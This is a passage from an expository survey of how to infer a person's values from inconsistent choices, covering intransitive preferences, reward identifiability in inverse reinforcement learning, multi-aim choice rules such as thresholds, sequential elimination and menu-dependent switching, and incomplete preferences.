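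One participant chose each gamble over the next in the list between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight participants formed at least one cycle, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. By Tversky's test, the result was statistically significant for five participants. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

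A second experiment used college applicants whose profiles showed intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Among 15 students selected from 36, about 31% of the sets of three applicants produced cycles, compared with the 20% that the best-fitting consistent model predicted. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One of them, shown the record, supposed there had been a mistake, but called the rule behind the cycles "a reasonable way to make choices". It is hard to classify the cycles as either error or competing aims when the student accepted the rule but thought its result was a mistake.

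Tversky also worked out when comparing options attribute by attribute leads to cycles. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the differences between options x and y on each attribute, measured in subjective value. The person prefers x to y when

φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + … > 0

where each function φ converts a difference into an advantage or disadvantage. With three or more attributes, this rule is sure to avoid cycles only if every φ is a straight line through zero, and in that case it is a weighted sum. May's majority rule is far from a straight line, since it counts every advantage as 1 however large it is. A cycle can therefore come from someone who considers every attribute in every choice, with no lapse of attention and no change of mood.

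### What re-analysis left of the result

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe how Tversky's statistical case weakened. Tversky tested a set of inequalities, and ordinary significance thresholds are wrong for data that fall just outside such a set. When Iverson and Falmagne applied the correct thresholds in 1985, only one of the violations remained significant. Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reached the opposite conclusion in 2005, when Tversky's account did better than the other models in their Bayesian comparison. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out the model they think most plausible, in which a person's ranking is consistent at every moment but can change over time.

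They illustrate it with a student who keeps offering an adviser two of three places to meet. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 of 30. The student concludes that the adviser's preferences are irrational, but she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her three rankings match the three in May's table.

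The adviser has one aim, a short walk, and the missing context is which building she teaches in that day. But the counts would be the same if she always taught in one building and had three aims, following each on a different day of the week. Recording the weekday would make her choices predictable in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to move her Monday class to another building and see whether her choice of meeting place changed too.

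A person who always has some consistent ranking can produce majority cycles, but not every set of frequencies. For any three options, the frequencies must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Suppose someone prefers x to y 90% of the time and y to z 90% of the time. Both preferences must hold at once at least 80% of the time, so they must choose x over z at least that often. Choosing x over z only 70% of the time breaks the rule, even though the majority choices are still transitive. The adviser's frequencies give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the most the rule allows.

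When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six broke the inequality somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. The participant who chose the first gamble over the last in 15% of choices broke it in six places, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could explain all six. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, using updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. Two of the 54 sets of results broke the inequality significantly, both from the same person. In simulations, the test caught about 77% of randomly generated violations, so the scarcity of significant results was not simply due to a weak test.

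The result weakly supports the switching model, which also gives the person a consistent ranking at each moment. Regenwetter and colleagues tested a model that allows any mixture of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles, and its fit doesn't show that those rankings express lasting aims such as safety or a big prize. They acknowledge that a mixture of inconsistent preferences might fit the same data. Their participants also had to pick one gamble every time, even if they had no preference, and forced choices between equally good options can look like wavering between aims.

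A conflict of values doesn't always produce a majority cycle, because a cycle takes at least three rankings. If a person switches between two rankings, one favouring comfort and the other health, the more frequent one wins every majority. A learner that detects conflict by looking for cycles will therefore miss this one.

### Redescribing the options

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), by the economist Amartya Sen, gives a well-known example of an inconsistency that disappears once the observer knows more. A guest wants as much cake as possible but is too polite to take the largest slice. Offered a small and a medium slice, the guest takes the small one. When a large slice is also offered, the guest takes the medium one. Removing the large slice, which the guest had not chosen, changes the guest's choice, which violates property alpha.

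A single utility function fits the guest's choices if each slice is described by its size and by whether it is the largest on the plate. For example, the sizes could be worth 1, 2 and 3, with 5 subtracted for taking the largest. With two slices on offer, the small one scores 1 and the medium one −3, so the guest takes the small one. With three, the scores are 1, 2 and −2, so the guest takes the medium one. The diner who orders steak only where there are frog's legs also becomes consistent if "steak from a good kitchen" counts as a different dish from "steak from an unknown kitchen".

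This suggests an objection to mixtures in general. If a more complete description would always remove the apparent conflict, one utility function is enough, and the extra ones only make up for missing detail.

The objection is mathematically correct. If each option's description includes the whole menu and the date, no option ever appears twice, so no two choices can conflict. A function that gives 1 to whatever the person picked and 0 to everything else then fits perfectly. But it would fit equally well if the person chose by rolling dice, and it can't predict tomorrow's choices, because every option will be new. The guest's redescription is better because it predicts that the guest will take the third slice if the host adds a fourth, still larger one.

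A useful redescription also has to name something the person cares about, as the guest cares about not taking the largest slice. To remove the cycle from May's experiment, the learner would have to treat "A, when the alternative is B" and "A, when the alternative is C" as different marriage partners. A student choosing a spouse has no obvious reason to care who the other candidate was, so the label only records which criteria decided the choice. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that in some situations, typically competitive ones, an option's worth does depend on what the person turned down. The dealer who profits from cyclical preferences can't exploit people in these situations, because what they get back at the end of the cycle is not what they started with.

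It is also unclear whether anyone should expect choices to be consistent across menus. Nurmi reports May's view that a statement of preference should specify the menu and the experimental setting. On that view, if someone picks A from A and B, and B from B and C, only observation can show what they would pick from A and C. Nurmi also argues that a rational person need not always be consistent, since the grounds for preferring A to B may differ from the grounds for preferring B to C.

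Even if redescribing the options lets one utility function fit the guest's choices, the guest still has two aims. The function adds a score for cake to a penalty for bad manners, so it is a weighted sum of two primitive utilities.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Separating aims from mistakes is harder, because a mistake is a failure to do what best serves one's values, which the observer doesn't know. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

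Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do. Whatever someone does to help the person, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

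The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, and the main result of the paper is that this fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person values exactly the actions they take and is perfectly rational.
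- The person disvalues exactly the actions they take and is perfectly irrational.

Any planner and reward function together determine the behaviour, so describing them takes at least about as much code as describing the behaviour. Each absurd explanation adds only a line or two to that minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of someone's values and biases will be longer. They also show that reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length with the opposite values. They call these results semi-formal because they depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is very short.

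Saying that a person values exactly what they do is the same as giving them a trivial utility function that assigns 1 to every choice they made. This function fits any behaviour because it never treats a choice as an error.

The theorem also applies to mixtures. Someone who spends 60% of evenings on the sofa and 40% at the gym may value both comfort and health. They may instead value only health and give in to laziness on 60% of evenings, or value only comfort and give in to social pressure on 40%. These explanations imply different advice, but observing more evenings cannot show which is right because all three predict the same behaviour.

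Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", by which they mean assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation can't supply. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Inference with an explicit model of error

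*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows what such assumptions can achieve. Its learner allows for random noise, false beliefs and one bias, hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward after a delay d in proportion to 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and d is in days, this person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100.

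In the main example, Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop, and when she gets close she goes in and has a donut instead. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner given only the places where they ate would infer opposite preferences. Their routes provide more evidence, because Alice could have gone to a nearer branch of the same donut shop if she had wanted a donut from the start. The learner therefore infers that either her choices are very noisy or she values the café more than the donut, but not by enough to resist.

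Evans and colleagues then gave the learner three episodes in which the person chose the donut shop twice and the café once. The learner put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, which is not much better than even. This probability rises if the learner's prior gives less weight to very noisy choices. A learner without the bias in its model inferred a preference for donuts and treated one of the trips as noise.

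To check whether such inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues showed the two routes to 120 people who had already seen the same person go to the café earlier. The participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. This is evidence that the learner's assumptions about temptation match people's ordinary ones. It can't show that those assumptions are correct, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no true preferences to compare with the answers.

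The model also assumes that temptation is an error. A mixture model could instead give Alice two aims, health and pleasure, with health governing her choices when she is far from the donut shop and pleasure governing them when she is near it. Both models can predict the same walk. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utility as what Alice really prefers, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say no observer can avoid.

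### The cost of a wrong assumption

A learner's conclusions about a person's values can depend heavily on its model of error. Suppose the café is better for a person by 1 unit of utility, but the donut shop's closeness adds 1.5 units of temptation. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the temptation included, the person picks the café about 38% of the time. Learners that assume different amounts of temptation can all predict this percentage exactly and still disagree about which place is better, or by how much. A learner that assumes no temptation concludes that the donut shop is better by 0.5, and more observations only make it more confident. One that assumes a temptation of 1.5 correctly concludes that the café is better by 1, and one that assumes 2.5 concludes that the café is better by 2.

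Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the general problem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and a model is misspecified when it is wrong about how people choose. Some mistakes are harmless. For example, a learner that correctly assumes Bradley-Terry-style noise but misjudges its amount gets the sizes of the utilities wrong but their order right. Misjudging how strongly the person discounts the future is more serious, and none of the standard models is robust to it. In a 2024 follow-up, Skalse and Abate found that even slight misspecification can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

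In the café example, an experiment would help more than a better guess. If the donut shop and the café were the same distance away, the person should pick the café 73% of the time, which would reveal both the preference and the size of the temptation. This still assumes that distance affects only temptation. But a shorter walk also saves time, and someone who picks the nearer shop for that reason isn't making a mistake.

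### A diagnostic procedure

A learner that can ask questions and arrange choices can rule out much of the ambiguity in five steps. The example here is the person who divides their evenings between the sofa and the gym.

1. Repeat the same choice on different evenings, with other choices in between, and let the person answer that they have no preference or cannot decide. If the answers hardly vary, noise is not the explanation. If they do vary, make the sofa more comfortable. A noisy chooser will then go to the gym less often, while someone whose mood decides between comfort and health will go as often as before.

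2. Record the circumstances, such as the weather, the day and how tired the person is, and look for a consistent ranking within each. When a circumstance does account for the choices, ask whether it changed the options or the aim. A gym that closes early on Fridays changes the options.

3. Offer choices where the aims can't conflict, such as a walk in good weather or the same walk in the rain. A careless person will sometimes get these wrong too. Someone torn between comfort and health should have no trouble with them.

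4. Look for mistakes by removing their likely causes. Correct any false beliefs about the gym, have the person choose a day ahead when the sofa is less tempting, and show them the pattern in their choices. If they disown some of the choices, the learner can treat those as errors, but it should record this as an assumption, since the person's judgement on a calm morning is not automatically the right one.

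5. Fit the remaining choices with separate utilities for comfort and health, and use them to predict choices from a menu the person has not seen. Then repeat the analysis with a different assumption about which choices were errors. If the advice to the person changes, the choices have not settled the matter, and the learner should ask the person before acting on either answer.

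## Choosing how the utilities produce a choice

A modeller who has decided that a person aims for comfort and health still needs a rule that turns these two aims into a choice. Economists and psychologists have proposed many, and five of the main ones produce a choice from every set of options.

The comfort and health scores in the evening example are 10 and 0 for the sofa, 7 and 7 for the walk, and 0 and 10 for the gym. The three pairs and the full set make four menus that offer a real choice. Someone who always picks the same option from a given menu has two possible picks from each pair and three from the full set, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns. A rule that fits is more informative if it allows only a few of these patterns, since a rule that allows all 24 would fit anybody.

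### Weighted sum

The person picks the option x with the highest total

w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + …

where the weights w are the same on every menu. The total is itself a utility function, so only six of the 24 patterns are possible, one for each ranking of the three options. With weights of 0.6 on comfort and 0.4 on health, the ranking is walk, sofa, gym.

*Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* (Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer, 2019) points out that a sum with fixed weights obeys property alpha however many utilities go into it, so a hundred aims explain a cycle no better than one. Adding Bradley-Terry noise doesn't help much either, because in the standard extension of that model to longer menus, the odds of choosing the sofa over the walk stay the same whether or not the gym is open.

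A weighted sum also rules out some compromises. If the walk scored 4 on both aims, no weights would make it the best of the three, because either the sofa or the gym would always total at least 5. A model of someone who kept choosing that walk over the other two would need a third aim or a different rule.

### Lexicographic order

A lexicographic order ranks options the way a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If health comes first, the person prefers x to y when

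health(x) > health(y), or health(x) = health(y) and comfort(x) > comfort(y)

No two of the three options tie on health, so comfort never matters and the ranking is gym, walk, sofa. This is still a single ranking, with no cycles. A weighted sum gives the same ranking when the weight on comfort is below 0.3, so choices among these options can't show which of the two rules the person follows.

A new option could distinguish a weighted-sum chooser from a lexicographic one. Suppose a swim scores 9.9 on health and 10 on comfort. A weighted-sum chooser would switch to the swim, while a lexicographic chooser would stay at the gym because it scores a tenth of a point higher on health. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, doubt that many people are so rigid. Price may matter most to someone buying a house, but very few buyers would turn down a much better neighbourhood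 to save a few dollars.

### Adding thresholds

Tversky's participants, who ignored small differences in the chance of winning, suggest a more flexible version. The person goes through the aims f₁, f₂ and so on in order of importance, and stops at the first one for which

|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| > σᵢ

where σᵢ is the smallest difference worth noticing. The option that scores higher on that aim wins. Suppose health comes first, with a threshold σ, and comfort settles the near-ties, with no threshold of its own. The table shows how the choices change as σ rises.

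| Health threshold σ | Choices from pairs | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Gym over walk, walk over sofa, gym over sofa | Gym |
| 3 to just under 7 | Walk over gym, gym over sofa, walk over sofa | Walk |
| 7 to just under 10 | Sofa over walk, walk over gym, gym over sofa | Walk |
| 10 or more | Sofa over walk, walk over gym, sofa over gym | Sofa |

The choices in the third row form a cycle. The walk is 7 points healthier than the sofa, and the gym is 3 points healthier than the walk. With a threshold of 8, the person ignores both differences and chooses by comfort. But the gym is 10 points healthier than the sofa, which is above the threshold, so the person chooses the gym over the sofa.

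A cycle leaves it unclear what the person should pick from the full set, since every option loses to another. Manzini and Mariotti solve this by applying each aim to the whole menu in turn. At each step, the person discards every remaining option that falls short of the best remaining score by more than the threshold. With a threshold of 8, the person first discards the sofa because the gym is 10 points healthier, then picks the walk over the gym because it is more comfortable. With only the sofa and the walk available, the same person picks the sofa, so adding the gym changes their choice even though they don't pick the gym.

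Thresholds can explain some well-known oddities in people's choices. For example, a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but wait for the $110 when both sums are a month away. Hyperbolic discounting explains this reversal, but Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, show that ordinary discounting is enough if the person chooses the larger sum whenever the discounted values are close. Suppose money loses 20% of its value with each day of delay, and the threshold is $5. Tomorrow's $110 is worth only $88 today, so the person takes the $100, because the difference exceeds the threshold. When both sums are a month away, each is worth about a dime today, so the difference is below the threshold and the person chooses the $110. The two explanations lead to different advice, because only hyperbolic discounting implies that the person will regret the change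 of mind.

The other oddity involves risk. Most people prefer a sure prize of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair divides every chance in the first by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. But this also divides the gap in expected utility by four. If the gap is then below the threshold, the person chooses the option with the bigger prize.

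Manzini and Mariotti's 2012 paper proves that the rule can reproduce any choices from pairs, however erratic, given a suitable list of aims. Tversky had thought nearly the opposite, that the rule was "likely to be too restrictive in many contexts". The proof gives each option its own aim, which scores that option 1, every option it beats −1 and all others 0, with a threshold of 1. In any pair, the winner's own aim produces a gap of 2, which exceeds the threshold, so the winner is chosen. These aims are not plausible as a person's motives. Testing the rule therefore requires either choices from menus of three or more options or a short list of aims fixed in advance.

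### Sequential elimination

In their 2004 paper, Manzini and Mariotti drop the scores altogether. An aim only has to say, for some pairs of options, that one eliminates the other. The person starts with the menu S and applies the aims in a fixed order:

M₀(S) = S

Mᵢ(S) = the options in Mᵢ₋₁(S) that nothing else in Mᵢ₋₁(S) eliminates under aim i

A person can apply their aims one after another, discarding options at each step, and choose whatever remains at the end. With two aims, Manzini and Mariotti call this a rational shortlist method. For example, an investor might first discard every portfolio that is clearly riskier than another, even if some portfolios can't be compared for risk, and then choose the remaining one with the highest expected return.

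In the evening example, if the gym eliminates the sofa on grounds of health and comfort decides among the remaining options, the choices are the same as with a health threshold of 8, including the cycle. More generally, when the number of menus is finite, threshold rules and elimination rules can explain exactly the same choices, provided that no single aim in the elimination rule contains a cycle.

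Elimination still can't produce every pattern of choices. An option that beats each of its rivals in a pair must also win the full menu, because the first aim that separates it from each rival removes that rival, and no aim removes the winner. Manzini and Mariotti prove more generally that someone who chooses by elimination either satisfies property alpha or has a cycle somewhere in their choices from pairs. With three options, this leaves only the six rankings and six patterns with a cycle, out of 24 patterns in total, however many aims there are.

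With more options, a person's choices fit a shortlist of two aims exactly when they meet two conditions. First, if the person picks the same option from two menus, they must also pick it when the menus are combined. Second, if they pick steak when the only other option is chicken, and still pick steak when many pizzas are added, they can't pick chicken from a menu of steak, chicken and only some of those pizzas. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) gives these conditions and the ones for three aims.

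The diner in the story orders chicken over steak, but steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Whether elimination can explain this depends on how the diner would choose between chicken and frog's legs, which the story leaves out. If they would take the chicken, it wins both of its pairs and should also win the full menu, so no sequence of aims will work. If they would take frog's legs over chicken, and steak over frog's legs, the pairs form a cycle and two aims are enough. Under the first aim, frog's legs eliminate chicken and steak eliminates frog's legs in the same round. The second aim ranks chicken above steak and is needed only when there are no frog's legs.

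Even when elimination fits a person's choices, those choices may not determine the aims. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) gives an example with the same pattern as the cyclic evenings: walk over gym, gym over sofa, sofa over walk, and the walk when all three are available. A computer search found 12 different pairs of aims that produce this pattern. If both aims must be transitive, meaning that whatever beats x also beats everything x beats, only one pair remains. In the evening example, this is the natural pair, in which the gym eliminates the sofa and comfort decides the rest.

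Akgün and Gerasimou also found 11 explanations of the same pattern that involve no conflict of aims. In one, the person has a single ranking, with the walk first, the gym second and the sofa last, but doesn't always notice every option. When the choice is between the sofa and the walk, they don't notice the walk. A learner that doesn't model inattention would wrongly attribute these choices to a conflict between comfort and health.

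The same paper tests these models one person at a time, which is rare in this literature. In two experiments, people chose from menus drawn from four or five options. A single ranking perfectly fitted most people's choices. Shortlists and limited attention together explained nearly all the rest. Limited attention explained more people's choices, but it would also have fitted more sets of purely random choices. One person's choices often had thousands of perfect explanations with four options and hundreds of thousands with five, before Akgün and Gerasimou narrowed them down by preferring those closest to ordinary rational choice. Fitting a single ranking and treating a few choices as mistakes usually gave just one answer.

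### Switching by menu

Kalai and colleagues allow the person to use a different ranking on different menus:

choice from S = the best option in S under ranking k(S)

where k(S) is the ranking that the person applies to menu S. A change of menu, unlike a change of mood, is something an observer can see, and the person makes the same choice when the same menu comes round again. For the diner, k(S) depends only on whether S includes frog's legs.

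Kalai and colleagues give another example in which the rule is nearly as simple. A person tries to be as moral as possible, but gives up on morality when it would leave them too badly off. Let u measure how moral an option is and v how good it is for the person. From each menu, the person picks the option with the highest u if its v is above some minimum v*, and otherwise picks the option with the highest v.

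In the evening example, health replaces morality and comfort replaces self-interest, with a minimum comfort of 3. Between the sofa and the walk, the person chooses the walk because it is healthier and comfortable enough. Between the walk and the gym, the gym is healthier but too uncomfortable, so they go by comfort and choose the walk again. For the same reason, they choose the sofa over the gym. The walk wins both its pairs, but when all three options are available, the person rejects the gym as too uncomfortable, goes by comfort and chooses the sofa, much like someone who plans a hard workout, dreads it and ends up doing nothing. Sequential elimination can't produce this pattern, however many aims it uses.

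The inconsistency disappears if the person switches from health to comfort when the healthiest option isn't *healthy* enough, instead of when it isn't comfortable enough. The procedure still involves two motives, but Kalai and colleagues show that one ranking explains all the choices. Options above the minimum health level come first, in order of health, and the rest follow in order of comfort. Someone's choices can therefore require fewer rankings than the person has aims.

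Switching by menu can explain all 24 patterns if the modeller may choose any two rankings after seeing the data. If the modeller fixes the rankings in advance as comfort and health, switching can explain only 16, because the person still never picks the walk from the full set.

### Compromise that depends on the menu

In the fifth model, the person weighs all the aims in every choice, but the way they combine them depends on what is available. Rosenfeld and colleagues write a general version as

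score of x on menu S = Σ wᵢ(S) · μ(uᵢ(x) − rᵢ(S))

Here wᵢ(S) is the weight of aim i on menu S, and rᵢ(S) is a reference point, such as the worst score on the menu. The function μ converts a score's distance from the reference point into value. If the weights and reference points are constant and μ is linear, the formula is the ordinary weighted sum.

Marketing researchers developed some models of this type to explain why people like middle options. In one version, the reference point is the worst score on the menu and μ is a power function, which can make the first few points above the worst count the most. Suppose μ is a square root and comfort counts double:

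score = 2√(comfort − lowest comfort on the menu) + √(health − lowest health on the menu)

When the only options are the sofa and the walk, the walk has the lowest comfort, so it gets no credit for comfort. It scores √7, or about 2.6, and the sofa scores 2√3, or about 3.5, so the person takes the sofa. When the gym is also available, the lowest comfort drops to 0, and the walk gets credit for its 7 points of comfort. The walk now scores about 7.9, against 6.3 for the sofa and 3.2 for the gym. The person therefore picks the walk from the full set, even though the sofa beats each of the other options in a pair.

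Neither elimination nor switching between comfort and health can produce this pattern. The menu-dependent model can, with the same two utilities and one formula, which is a point in its favour. But if the weights may change freely from menu to menu, it too allows all 24 patterns.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied how much a class of such models can explain. Their index of irrationality counts violations of property alpha. Roughly, a menu adds one to the index if the person passes over an option there that they pick from some larger menu, though the full definition also has a condition on the menu's size. The person with the health threshold of 8, the person who gives up on health when it is too uncomfortable and the person who likes compromises all have an index of 1, and in each case the violation occurs when the menu is just the sofa and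 the walk. The index measures how far someone's choices depart from a single ranking, but not why they do.

The working version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, shows that almost any model in the class needs at most five utilities ("reasons") for each departure ("mistake"). This result assumes scale invariance, which means that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number never changes the choice. Rosenfeld and colleagues' account of the result also includes one utility for the consistent choices, so someone with an index of 1 needs at most six utilities, though the compromise example needed only two.

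For each mistake, the proof builds a group of up to five utilities. The group determines the choice from the menu where the mistake occurs, and from smaller menus within it that contain the chosen option, but its utilities cancel out on all other menus. Scale invariance lets the theorist make some groups stronger than others, so that the right one determines the choice wherever groups overlap. The utilities in each group are there only to account for one choice, and there is no reason to expect any of them to resemble comfort or health.

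Ambrus and Rozen conclude that even a researcher who knows exactly how a person combines their aims usually can't test the theory without a limit on the number of aims. They call for reliable information about that number from some other source.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the general formula on records of what people clicked on travel and news websites, using neural networks to supply the weights and reference points. On flights, it predicted the click 45.4% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the best method that obeys property alpha. The gains on hotels (31.5% against 31.3%) and news articles (38.0% against 37.7%) were tiny. The model had 24 utilities, but the first four gave about 90% of the improvement, which suggests that a few utilities can provide most of the benefit. However, the data pooled the clicks of many people and contained very little information about each, so the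 four utilities could belong to different kinds of traveller rather than to one person.

### The danger of explaining too much

The clearest results on this problem concern switching by menu. Any choices among N options can be explained by N rankings, each with a different option first. Whatever the person picks from a menu, the ranking that puts it first explains the choice after the fact.

Kalai and colleagues save one ranking with a short argument:

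1. Let b be any option that the person does not pick from the full set.
2. For each of the other N − 1 options, write down a ranking that puts that option first and b second.
3. If the person picks something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice.
4. If the person picks b, the menu can't be the full set, so some option x is missing from it. In the ranking that puts x first, b is the best of the options that remain.

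If someone never picks the walk from the full set, b can be the walk. The recipe then gives the rankings sofa > walk > gym and gym > walk > sofa, which happen to be the comfort and health rankings. If someone does pick the walk from the full set, b could be the sofa, and the recipe gives walk > sofa > gym and gym > sofa > walk. These rankings fit the person's choices just as well, but they rank the options by neither comfort nor health.

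To see why most patterns need all N − 1 rankings, suppose N − 2 were enough. Then at least two options come first in none of them. Call these a and b, with a ranked above b in at most half of the rankings. Take any menu that contains a, b and the top option of every ranking that places a above b. The person can never pick a from it, because those rankings lead to their own top options and all the others place b above a. When N is large, a huge number of menus fit this description, and a person choosing at random would almost certainly pick a from at least one of them. With 20 options, Kalai and colleagues' formula implies that fewer than 0.2% of all possible patterns can be produced with fewer than 19 rankings.

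A good fit with two or three rankings is therefore unlikely to be luck. A model with few utilities still has a reasonable chance of fitting real people, because nobody would ever follow most of the conceivable patterns that the theorem counts. In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that many of the ways people violate consistency are related and reflect systematic principles.

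Kalai and colleagues warn that a small set of rankings is not necessarily meaningful. One of their examples is a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine, perhaps believing that the cheapest is undrinkable. The number of rankings needed to explain this habit grows with the logarithm of the number of wines, so a list of 16 requires four. None of the four is likely to reflect the diner's fear of bad wine. Adding quality to the description of each wine would explain the choices much better.

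Another example is a voter who always picks the median candidate on a scale from left to right. With 100 candidates, explaining the voter's choices requires more than 40 rankings and possibly as many as 91. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the voter may be better described as balancing two opposed aims in every choice, with a compromise that depends on the menu. The number of rankings is large because the model assumes that the voter follows one aim at a time, so a modeller who used that number to measure complexity would mistake a simple habit for a very complicated one.

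Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that finding the smallest set of rankings that explains a person's choices is NP-complete when those choices come from an arbitrary collection of menus. No known method is guaranteed to solve large problems of this kind in a reasonable time. When one ranking is enough, finding it is easy. A sensible learner will therefore try one ranking first, then two, and treat a need for many more as a sign that its model is the wrong kind.

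Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, object that switching rankings by menu can't be tested because the person may use whichever ranking gives the desired result. In their alternative, the person names every option they would accept instead of choosing one, and they accept any option that is best under at least one ranking. On the full set, someone with the comfort and health rankings would accept the sofa and the gym but not the walk. This model can be tested because it requires an acceptable option to stay acceptable when other options are removed from the menu.

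Such answers can't show how the person combines the aims. Alcantud and colleagues prove that requiring the support of a majority of the aims, or of any other fixed share, explains exactly the same behaviour as requiring the support of one. The proof lets the modeller use as many aims as necessary, and each aim may compare the options in any way. Once again, the choices are informative only if the modeller has some other basis for limiting the aims.

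### Matching patterns to models

Each row of the table lists a set of choices a person might make in the evening example and the most restrictive rules that explain those choices using only comfort and health. More permissive rules often fit too. For example, menu-dependent compromise with unrestricted weights fits the first five rows.

| Sofa or walk | Walk or gym | Sofa or gym | All three | Rules to try first | Rules that cannot fit |
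|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Walk | Sofa | Walk | Weighted sum | Lexicographic order without thresholds; switching between comfort and health |
| Walk | Gym | Gym | Gym | Weighted sum or lexicographic order, which only new options can tell apart | None of the five |
| Sofa | Walk | Gym | Walk | Lexicographic order with a threshold, or sequential elimination | Weighted sum; lexicographic order without thresholds; switching between comfort and health |
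| Walk | Walk | Sofa | Sofa | Switching by menu, with health first unless it is too uncomfortable | Weighted sum; lexicographic order; sequential elimination |
| Sofa | Walk | Sofa | Walk | Menu-dependent compromise | Weighted sum; lexicographic order; sequential elimination; switching between comfort and health |
| Varies between evenings | Varies | Varies | Varies | Switching by mood, or one of the five rules with noise | All five without noise |

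## When the person cannot rank two options

All five rules end with the person picking an option. But someone comparing an evening on the sofa with an evening at the gym may be unable to say which would be better for them, however long they think about it. If they decide by tossing a coin, their choice doesn't reveal a preference.

In economics, completeness is the assumption that a person can either rank any two options or judge them equally good. Preferences described by a utility function are always complete, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Without completeness, two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

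### Better under every admissible utility

A person with two aims and no settled way to weigh them can still make some comparisons. The usual model gives them a set of admissible utility functions, which are the ones they have not ruled out as ways of judging the options. Option x is at least as good as option y when

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every admissible u

Option x is better than option y if every one of the person's utility functions gives x at least as high a value as y, and at least one gives x a higher value. If one function gives x a higher value and another gives y a higher value, the options are incomparable.

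Suppose the person weighs comfort against health but has only narrowed the weight on comfort to a range. How many pairs of options they can rank depends on how wide the range is.

| Comfort weights the person allows | Sofa | Walk | Gym | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 | 7 | 0 to 10 | All three are incomparable |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 to 8 | 7 | 2 to 8 | All three are incomparable |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 to 6 | 7 | 4 to 6 | The walk is better than both; the sofa and the gym are incomparable |
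| Exactly 0.6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | Walk, then sofa, then gym |

The last row is the ordinary weighted-sum model. Even in the first row, the walk is better than the walk in the rain, which scores only 5 on each aim.

### The representation theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for a single utility function. It starts from a person's preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known chances. If these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and if mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes which is preferred, then the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of one utility function.

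*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory that drops completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options. Aumann doubted that assumption even as an ideal of rational choice. One of the paper's theorems was false as stated, but Aumann's 1964 correction showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

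The modern version comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They proved that, for any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones, preferences that satisfy the other standard conditions always come from some set U of utility functions:

lottery p is at least as good as lottery q if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in U

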